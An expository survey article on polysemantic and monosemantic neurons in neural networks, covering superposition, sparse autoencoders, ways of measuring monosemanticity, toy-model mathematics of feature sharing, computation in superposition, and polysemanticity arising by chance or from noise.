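# Training neural networks to be monosemantic, and whether polysemanticity is eliminated or relocated

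## Neurons with one meaning, neurons with several, and how they are told apart

An artificial neural network computes its output with many small units called neurons, and training on examples determines what each one responds to. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one property of the input, such as a curved edge in a photograph, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The paper used feature visualization, in which a computer adjusts an image until it excites the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures contained recognizable feline eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which is evidence that the neuron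 was not responding to some subtle trait common to cats and cars. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

These neurons make mechanistic interpretability harder. This field tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can understand, partly to predict whether the network will behave safely. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its neurons. A strong connection from a wheel detector to a car detector clearly means that wheels count as evidence for a car, but a strong connection from the cat-and-car neuron could concern either cats or cars. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another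 with five, that single connection stands for 25 possible relations, which people can't consider individually.

Researchers have therefore tried to train networks whose neurons each represent one thing. In at least one case, the neurons looked much more monosemantic, but polysemanticity remained in a part of the network that the main measurement did not cover. Whether such training removes polysemanticity or only moves it depends on what researchers measure and where.

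### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and contain the neurons. Between these steps the model often applies LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the vector to a standard size. Multiplying or dividing a vector by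 ten doesn't change the result of LayerNorm, so an activation that looks negligible before a LayerNorm can be sizeable after it.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. Sometimes that direction coincides with a single neuron, which is then monosemantic.

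There is reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons in some parts of a transformer but not in others. Rotating every vector in the residual stream and building the reverse rotation into whatever reads it would leave the model's output unchanged, so in theory no set of axes there is special. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change what it does. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, stressed that a privileged basis makes it plausible for features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. In practice, the residual stream's axes also stand out, despite the theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely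 used training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately along each axis.

### Polysemanticity is an observation, superposition an explanation

Writers often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, but polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. The hypothesis is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it has to give them directions that are not all at right angles. Reading off one feature then also picks up a bit of the others, an error called interference. If most features are rare, two that overlap seldom occur together, and the network may gain more from the extra features than it loses to interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out this account in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

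Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two features, *a* for "cat" and *b* for "car", and two neurons. Ignoring the nonlinear function, let the first neuron carry *a* + *b* and the second *a* − *b*. Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features. But there is room for both features, and their directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Half the sum of the neurons gives exactly *a*, and half the difference gives *b*. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features and whether a decoder can recover them, without reference to neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that neurons can also be polysemantic when features do not correspond to straight directions, or when representations have a compositional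 structure without distinct features.

If superposition is the cause, polysemanticity helps the network store features, and a network trained without it should perform worse or find another way to store the same features. Removing it should harm performance less if it has another cause. A neuron may come to respond to two features by chance during training, even though the layer has neurons to spare. Faults in the architecture may also be responsible, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), attributes the confusion in InceptionV1's late layers to them. Or the observer may fail to see that a neuron's meanings are related. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now thinks this happened with the classic examples from vision.

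### Train a readable network, or decompose a finished one

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described two ways to deal with polysemantic neurons, which were to "unfold" a trained network into pure features or to train a network without such neurons. The second approach is attractive because researchers could then interpret the neurons directly. Elhage and colleagues tried it with a new activation function because they suspected that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than undoing it afterwards.

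Bricken and colleagues tried to train monosemantic models, gave up after finding that neurons could stay mixed even where superposition was impossible, and turned to decomposition. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations. It approximates each activation vector **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a learned direction, and each *f* says how strongly that direction is present. Training minimizes the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The dictionary of directions can be far larger than the layer. For an MLP layer of 512 neurons they concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, many of which were much easier to interpret than the neurons. One responded to Arabic script, another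 to DNA sequences.

The reconstruction does not fully match the original activations. When the reconstruction from those 4,096 features replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. It is also unclear whether the features belong to the model. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

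Evidence is mixed on whether neurons need to be decomposed at all. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders split some of that model's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors missing from the known set. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the plain MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features for tracing circuits, the sets of units and connections that carry out a task. This is encouraging for people who want to work with neurons directly, but the result is about how few units a circuit needs, and a small circuit can still contain neurons with several meanings.

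### Measuring monosemanticity

No one has a list of a network's true features to check its neurons against, so every measure is indirect. The most careful work on single neurons concerns the curve detectors of InceptionV1, for which Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence. They generated images that excite the neurons, looked at which photographs do the same, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see one detector stop responding as its neighbour started. They also worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, checked which later neurons use the result, and set weights by hand to build a working imitation. Even this evidence did not rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus. Gathering it is far too slow for a network with thousands of neurons or more, so comparisons between training methods rely on quicker tests.

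**The strongest examples.** The quickest test is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and see if one description fits them. In a study by Elhage and colleagues, raters did this without knowing which model each neuron came from. The researchers later added a warning to their paper that a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. This is especially likely when training itself rewards strong activations that fit one meaning. The test also tends to omit inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, so a rater might label a neuron "music" without learning that it responds only to some kinds of music.

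Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole range of a unit's activations, which they divided into 11 equal intervals from zero to the unit's maximum. Each sampled interval was scored against the overall hypothesis about the unit. A rater scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis, and the median feature interval scored 12 out of a possible 14.

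A unit is much less likely to pass this test by accident, but the test leaves open how much weak activations should count. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. That share is only 25% among the faintest activations and 98% among the strong ones, so whether the feature is called monosemantic depends on how strong an activation must be to count. The same is true of neurons. Cammarata reports that a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one person will count as extra meanings and another as loosely related cases of the same meaning.

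One way to settle the matter is to test whether weak activations affect a model's predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero in a current language model, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. In that model, one can therefore ignore most weak activations without hurting its predictions much. The result does not carry over to a network with a LayerNorm directly after its neurons, because the LayerNorm can amplify weak activations.

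A language model can write and test descriptions of units in place of a person. It is given examples of a unit's activity, writes a description, and then predicts from the description alone how active the unit will be on new text. The description is scored by the accuracy of these predictions. This makes it possible to test thousands of units, but the result depends on the test text. If the test set mixes only the strongest examples with random text, on which most units are inactive, a description needs only to separate "very active" from "off", and weak activations again go unexamined. The tool that writes the descriptions can also miss patterns. Some of the apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron came just before the word "boat", and Cammarata's tool missed the connection because it looked only at preceding text.

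**Effects on the output.** The tests so far concern what makes a neuron fire, but researchers can also test how it affects the model's output. In a one-layer model, the neuron's outgoing weights show almost directly which words it makes more likely. Researchers can also ablate a neuron, setting its activation to zero or to its average, and see which predictions get worse, or hold its activation at a high value and see what the model writes. Input and output tests can disagree about whether a neuron is polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but it has a single effect on the output, which the automated description of its inputs did not mention.

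They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure would miss a neuron that contributed one concept on one input and an unrelated one on the next. Output weights can also mislead, because a neuron may favour certain words only in contexts where the rest of the network has already ruled them out. In deeper models, later layers also transform what a neuron adds, so its outgoing weights show only part of its effect.

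All these tests depend on a judgement about what counts as one concept. Tigges and colleagues try to reduce its role by grouping a neuron's activations according to which other neurons drive it and use its output. Counting the neuron's functions this way depends less on whether two texts look alike to a reader, but someone still has to decide how different two groups must be to count as separate functions.

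### What would count as elimination

If a new training method raises the share of neurons that a measure rates as monosemantic, it may have eliminated polysemanticity or relocated it to a component or range of activation that the measure does not examine. The network may also have stopped representing some features, in which case it should predict worse. And if the measure rated too few of the ordinary network's neurons as monosemantic, there was less polysemanticity to eliminate than people thought.

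Showing that polysemanticity has been eliminated therefore requires evidence that the network performs as well as an ordinary one of similar size, that each neuron responds to only one feature over the whole range of activations that affects the output, and that features are not still mixed elsewhere. The most informative experiment is to remove everything that the measure did not identify as monosemantic. If performance holds up, the monosemantic part was responsible for it, but if performance collapses, the removed part was contributing something that still needs explaining.

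Polysemanticity could persist within the MLP layer in three ways. The most obvious is through weak activations, particularly if a LayerNorm follows. It could also collect in a minority of neurons, which an average over all neurons would hide. If 90% of neurons are monosemantic but the other 10% do most of the computation, the average is nearly useless. Or features could exist only as patterns across groups of neurons. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. When they searched for neurons with Arabic among their 20 strongest examples, they found only one, and just one of its examples was Arabic. Someone examining the layer one neuron at a time would have concluded that the model had no particular representation of Arabic script.

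Outside the MLP layer, the residual stream and the vectors inside attention layers are natural places for polysemanticity to move to, because in theory they have no privileged basis, so nothing in the architecture encourages features to align with single axes. Elhage and colleagues expected the pressure towards superposition to be stronger there than among neurons. Ordinary transformers probably have mixed features in these places already, so showing that a change in training moved polysemanticity there requires a comparison with an ordinarily trained model. Whether or not it moved, a network whose neurons each have one meaning would not be monosemantic as a whole if its residual stream still mixed features.

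Routing can also make neurons look more monosemantic than they are. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few of a layer's many sub-networks, called experts. A neuron that would respond to both cats and cars looks like a cat neuron if the router never sends it any cars. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found signs of this in two such models. Their neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. No one has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the incoming token.

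## The mathematics of when sharing a neuron pays

A network that uses one neuron for two features saves a neuron, but it makes errors when the features occur together. Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough to work out when the saving is worth the errors. They generated the data themselves, so they knew the true features.

The input to their model is a list of numbers, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, one for each feature. An absent feature has the value 0, and a feature that is present has a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature has a probability *p* of being present, which is low for a sparse feature, and an importance *I*, which sets how much an error in that feature counts. The network has to pass the list through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, and then reconstruct it:

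**h** = *W***x**

**x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

The matrix *W* gives each feature *i* a direction **w**ᵢ in the hidden layer, its transpose *W*ᵀ reads the features back along the same directions, and **b** holds a learned constant for each output. Training minimizes the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)², the squared errors weighted by importance.

In one experiment, a network with two hidden dimensions had to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A feature can therefore be in one of three phases: ignored, sharing dimensions with others, or alone in its own dimension.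 Without the ReLU on the output, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand. It has two independent, equally important features, each present with probability *p*, and a one-dimensional hidden layer.

One option is to store *x*₁ exactly and always guess the mean of *x*₂, which is *p*/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of *x*₂. The square of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the mean of *x*₂² is *p*/3, and the variance is *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

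The other option is to give the features opposite directions, so that the hidden layer holds *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are correct, because the ReLU turns the unwanted negative value into zero. Errors arise only when both features are present, which happens with probability *p*². Both outputs are then off by the smaller of the two values. For example, if *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, each off by 0.3. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, so the expected squared error is *p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3.

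Sharing a neuron gives a smaller error than dropping a feature when *p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4, or *p* < 4/7. At *p* = 0.05 the errors are about 0.0008 and 0.0160, so sharing is better by a factor of about nineteen. That factor is 1/*p* − 3/4, which grows without limit as the features become rarer. This is because sharing causes errors only when the features appear together, whereas dropping a feature causes an error every time it appears.

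This result depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout of *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers only half the variance of each feature. Shi and colleagues show this for features that are either on or off, and it also holds here. Losing half the variance of each of the two features gives exactly the same total error as dropping one of them, so with a linear readout, sharing doesn't reduce the error at any *p*.

The threshold also depends on importance. If errors in the second feature count only *I* times as much as errors in the first, with *I* below 1, the same calculation shows that sharing gives the lower error when *p* is below 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). For a feature a tenth as important as its partner, the threshold is 0.16 instead of 0.57. Correlation also matters, because two features that never occur together can share a dimension without error. If they always occur together, the error from sharing is *p*/3,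 and sharing is never worthwhile. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues followed this pattern, tending to place features that exclude each other in opposite directions and features that occur together at right angles.

The comparison so far covers only two solutions, and training may find others. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found the same three phases with mostly sharp boundaries. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the constants **b**, and found another solution when both features are common and important. The two features get nearly equal weights with the same sign, so the hidden unit carries their sum, and the network can't recover which one is present. Such a unit is polysemantic, but mixing the features gives the network no extra capacity. In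 the example above, this solution has the same error as dropping one feature.

### From dimensions to neurons

The hidden dimension in this example has no nonlinear function of its own, so it isn't a neuron, and the example is closer to the residual stream than to an MLP layer. Adding a ReLU there would erase *x*₂, which the network stores as a negative number.

Elhage and colleagues next added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes its axes a privileged basis. They gave this network ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. As *p* fell, more neurons became polysemantic, and below about 0.04 each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. A weakness of the experiment is that copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. When the setup allowed it, training shifted the neurons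 into the range where a ReLU has no effect.

They therefore trained a third network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require the nonlinearity. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), a separate circuit for each feature would take two neurons per feature. With 100 features and 40 neurons, all neurons were monosemantic at *p* = 0.3. Around *p* = 0.01, neurons for the most important features were still mostly monosemantic, while the other neurons were highly mixed. At *p* = 0.001, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

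Many neurons in the intermediate range had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weak activations came from a mixture. Tests based on a neuron's strongest examples miss this pattern. The toy model shows that the pattern can arise simply because it lowers the error.

The network also limited the damage from sharing. Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the neuron's activation of 2 contributes the correct 1 to A's output and a spurious 4 to B's. When B is −1, the activation of ½ contributes the correct 1 to B's output and only a spurious ¼ to A's. Almost all the interference therefore falls on B. A second neuron pushes B's output down strongly when A is active, and the final ReLU turns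 the negative result into zero. This would be hard to work out from either neuron alone.

### Capacity and equal marginal benefit

With more than a few features, comparing arrangements one by one becomes impractical. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the problem as one of dividing a budget. They defined the capacity of feature *i*, the fraction of a dimension that it receives, as

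*C*ᵢ = (**w**ᵢ·**w**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. The product **w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ measures how much two directions overlap and is zero at right angles. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and each feature in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

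In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever of the features sharing dimensions received it. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would reduce the loss further. This equality can fail for features at the limits, because a feature's capacity can't go above 1 or below 0. An important feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would reduce the loss at least as much for it as for the others right up to that limit, and a minor feature gets none if even a small amount of capacity would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

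Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each additional bit of capacity helps a feature less than the last. With increasing returns, it is better to complete one feature than to start two, so every feature gets all or nothing. To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to compute Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, and its expected error is

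(*k* − 1) Σᵢ (|**w**ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ (**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term is the error from giving features the wrong weight, and the second is interference. The number *k* is the kurtosis of the features, which is high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. It multiplies only the first term, so interference matters relatively less when *k* is high. Returns diminish if *k* is above 3, the value for a bell curve. At or below 3, features never need to share.

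For features that are present with probability *p* and, when present, distributed uniformly over a range centered on zero, *k* is 9/(5*p*), so sharing begins below *p* = 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 in the two-feature example, although the task is different. At *p* = 0.05, *k* is 36, and features above some cutoff in importance get a whole dimension. A feature at half the cutoff gets 0.47 of a dimension, and features below about 6% of the cutoff get nothing. The cutoff depends on how many dimensions are available. If there are as many dimensions as features, every feature gets a whole one.

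Neurons can be polysemantic even when every feature has a capacity of 1, and so a whole dimension to itself, as in the earlier example of neurons carrying *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. This is because rotating all the feature directions together leaves every capacity unchanged, and in the squaring model it leaves the output unchanged too. The account therefore explains when features must overlap, but by itself it doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons when features don't have to overlap.

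How capacity is allocated also varies between models. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, features often stay at a capacity of ½ over a wide range of conditions, because arranging them in opposite pairs, with each pair in one dimension, is so effective. In the squaring model, capacity changes smoothly and the sharing features form one large group, so each neuron mixes many of them. The conclusion that sharing requires scarcity and sparsity is therefore more reliable than any particular threshold.

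### Limits on computing with shared neurons

Real layers store features and also compute new ones, such as "this text is French and concerns law" from "French" and "law". Theorists usually study this using features that are either on or off and the AND operation, which is on when both its inputs are on. One ReLU neuron can compute an AND as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), so computing all pairwise ANDs of *m* features takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 monosemantic neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features.

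Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer neurons are enough when *m* is large and only a few features are on at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its threshold so that it activates when at least two of those features are on. To read off "A and B", they average the neurons connected to both A and B. All of these neurons are active if A and B are on. If A and a third feature C are on instead, only the few that also connect to C are active, so the average stays near zero. No neuron in this construction has a single meaning, but a linear readout recovers every AND to within a chosen error ε.

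Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a limit on such savings. They considered a network whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of *K* ANDs, in any order. There are *K*! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least about *K* log *K* bits. A layer of *n* neurons that reads from *n* others has *n*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n* must be at least about √(*K* log *K*). The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on some inputs. It also implies that *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features, although the number they can store grows exponentially with *n*.

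The table lists the main results. They all concern features that are either on or off, with only a few on at once, and they all omit constant factors.

| Task | Neurons | Further conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store *K* features | log *K* suffice | No computation | Adler and Shavit |
| All pairwise ANDs of *m* features, each with its own input | (log⁸ *m*)/ε² suffice | Error below ε on every allowed input | Hänni and colleagues |
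| The same, with inputs already in superposition | √*m*/ε² suffice, up to logarithmic factors | The same, with specially chosen input directions | Hänni and colleagues |
| A circuit of many layers, each *m* features wide | *m*^(2/3)*s*² suffice, up to logarithmic factors | At most *s* features on at every step; may fail on a negligible share of inputs | Hänni and colleagues |
| Any ordered list of *K* ANDs | √*K* log *K* suffice | No errors; at most two inputs on; inputs and outputs in superposition | Adler and Shavit |
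| Any ordered list of *K* ANDs | At least √(*K* log *K*) | Fixed number of layers and of bits per weight | Adler and Shavit |

The network in the second row computes about *m*²/2 ANDs with very few neurons, which is consistent with the limit in the last row because the two results concern different tasks. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The neuron count also leaves out the readout that picks out each AND. The lower bound applies to a network that must be able to perform any task in a large family, so it doesn't limit how compactly a network could perform one particular task.

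We can also conclude little from these results about networks of practical size. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, log⁸ *m* is about 25 billion with base-2 logarithms. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion, so the advantage is only about twentyfold before including the factor 1/ε² and the unknown constants, which could cancel it. The resources needed for Adler and Shavit's construction grow exponentially with the number of features on at once.

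The lower bound also supports sharing only if neurons are the scarce resource. A network with one neuron per AND needs *K* neurons, but each has only two nonzero incoming weights. Listing the inputs to all *K* neurons takes about 2*K* log *m* bits, which is of the same order as the minimum that Adler and Shavit proved. Elhage and colleagues made a similar argument about computation. If a network had to compute only the neurons that are active on a given input, it could split a polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones with no extra computation, except on inputs where the features coincide and the shared neuron would have made errors anyway. Ordinary layers compute every neuron on every input, which is part of the reason sharing seems advantageous in them.

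A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which routes both inputs of an AND to the same small set of neurons, later appeared in small trained networks. Shi and colleagues describe less favourable evidence from experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The first network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A later study traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixture of features in the target. When the researchers removed the mixture and trained with squared error, the advantage disappeared, and the network handled half the features and dropped the others. It shared neurons only when they raised the errors to a higher power, which penalizes large errors more heavily.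 With the fourth power, each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

### Conditions in real networks

The theory shows that sharing is the best solution in these models when features outnumber dimensions and are sparse enough. To apply the theory to a real network, we would need to know how many features would be useful to the network, how often each occurs and how much each matters, and nobody has measured these.

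There are reasons to expect scarcity and sparsity in language models. These models store information about little-known people, whose names presumably make up far less than a millionth of the training text. Elhage and colleagues also point out that, as their model predicts, the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises in later layers, where features are more specific and so rarer. But Cammarata's explanation, that faults in the architecture disrupt the late layers, would also account for this pattern. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a large fraction of real features are sparse. They add that features may take more than two values, which their proofs don't cover.

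Elhage and colleagues think of features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. It assumes that neurons become monosemantic once there are enough of them, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Nothing in the models in this section requires features to overlap when a network has dimensions to spare. Yet *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that small networks trained to compute all pairwise ANDs did not form separate circuits even when they had one neuron available for every AND.

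## Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance in training

Training starts from random weights, so some neurons initially respond slightly to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both responses. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this produces polysemantic neurons even in layers with more neurons than features, where features don't have to share neurons. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

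### How a chance overlap becomes permanent

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by the same team, describes the mechanism in a network much like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The network has *n* features and *m* hidden neurons, with *m* at least as large as *n*, and its output is ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x**). Each training example contains exactly one feature. If *w*ᵢₖ is the weight of feature *i* on neuron *k*, training minimizes the sum over all features of

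(1 − |**w**ᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |*w*ᵢₖ|

where *j* runs over the other features. The first term is the error in reproducing the feature itself, which is zero when its weights have a total length of 1. The second term is interference. The third is a sparsity penalty of strength λ on the activity of the hidden neurons. These neurons have no nonlinear function, but the penalty applies to each one separately and so makes them a privileged basis.

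At the start, every feature has small random weights on all the neurons. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero at the same speed, while the first term makes weights grow in proportion to their size, so large weights grow and small ones shrink. Once a feature's total length has settled, the threshold between growing and shrinking is the sum of its squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. For weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, that is 0.98/1.6, or about 0.61, so only the first weight grows. The threshold rises as the smaller weights disappear, until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one where its starting weight happened to be largest.

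Two features may have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature also activates the other's output. The interference term then shrinks both weights, and the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the neuron ends up with a weight of 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. The output ReLU prevents any error, so the neuron continues to represent both features. Opposite pairs also form when neurons are scarce, but here other neurons are unused. Training still does not separate the features, because the loss is exactly what it would be if each had its own neuron.

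Researchers use sparsity penalties to get cleaner neurons, and this one does clean up most of them. Without it, the neurons would not be a privileged basis, and features would generally be spread over many of them. But the penalty also keeps training from separating features that share a neuron by accident. Suppose training gives one of these features a small weight δ on an idle neuron while keeping the length of its weight vector at 1. Its overlap with the other feature falls by only about δ²/2, while the sum of its weights rises by about δ. For a small enough step, the added penalty always outweighs the gain, so gradual training can't undo the mixture, even if the mixture causes some errors.

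Sharing a neuron causes no error in this model, because features never occur together. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that if features did occur together, most of the polysemantic neurons would probably disappear. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide. The calculation for two features in one dimension supports this reply, since the error from sharing is about 0.00003 when each feature is present 1% of the time. However, errors early in training could push features onto separate neurons before the penalty fixes them in place, and the team did not vary how often features coincide in its experiments.

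A more serious limitation is that the mechanism needs neurons with negative activations. A ReLU neuron has none, so it can't keep two features apart by sign. The model does not explain the InceptionV1 neuron that is active for both cats and cars. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that sharing a neuron could also be harmless if the context shows which of the two features is present. Sparsity penalties on activations are also uncommon in practice, although Shi and colleagues note that noise can preserve a chance overlap too.

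### Counting the collisions

The expected number of polysemantic neurons can be estimated as in the birthday problem, which asks how likely two people in a group are to share a birthday. Any two features have a probability of 1/*m* of having their largest starting weights on the same neuron. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is 32,640/4,096, or about 8. The two weights have opposite signs in half of these collisions, which leaves about 4 polysemantic neurons. The team's formula, *n*²/(4*m*), gives exactly 4.

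The experiments used networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the total number of neurons, as predicted, and the predicted constant of ¼ was fairly accurate.

Counting pairs can still work for the narrowest layer, where three or more features often start on the same neuron, because each neuron effectively has two places, one positive and one negative, that can each hold only one feature. If features that lose a place settle at random in the free ones, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is *n*(*n* − 1)/(4*m* − 2). For 256 features and 256 neurons, this is 63.9, compared with 64 from the team's formula.

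| Neurons, for 256 features | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 16,384 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.8% |

The last row extrapolates beyond the widths that the team tested.

### Noise and redundant codes

Noise during training may also produce polysemantic neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists this among the main explanations of polysemanticity. This explanation comes from *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024), which treats a network as a noisy communication channel. Its example of noise is dropout, which sets a random fraction of the neurons to zero at each training step.

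If a layer can carry an amount of information *C* and has no redundancy, each dropout layer loses a fraction *D* of what reaches it, so *C*(1 − *D*)ᴺ remains after *N* layers. A redundant code lets each layer restore what dropout removed, so the network can carry *C*(1 − *D*) through all *N* layers. With 10% dropout and ten layers, the network carries 35% of *C* without redundancy and 90% with it.

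Redundancy can make neurons polysemantic. Suppose feature A activates neurons 1 and 2, feature B activates neurons 2 and 3, and A and B never occur together. Neuron 2 is polysemantic, and if any one neuron drops out, the other two still show whether A, B or neither is present. The same protection with monosemantic neurons would take four, two for each feature. Redundancy therefore leads to polysemantic neurons only when there are too few neurons to give each feature its own spare copies, and in this respect the explanation is closer to scarcity than to chance.

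Marshall and Kirchner tested their account on networks trained to reproduce images. They found that more dropout concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. But rotating the activations would not change how the variance is distributed across directions, so this result can't show whether individual neurons are polysemantic. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) nevertheless relies on their account in a method for detecting inputs unlike a specialized language model's training data.

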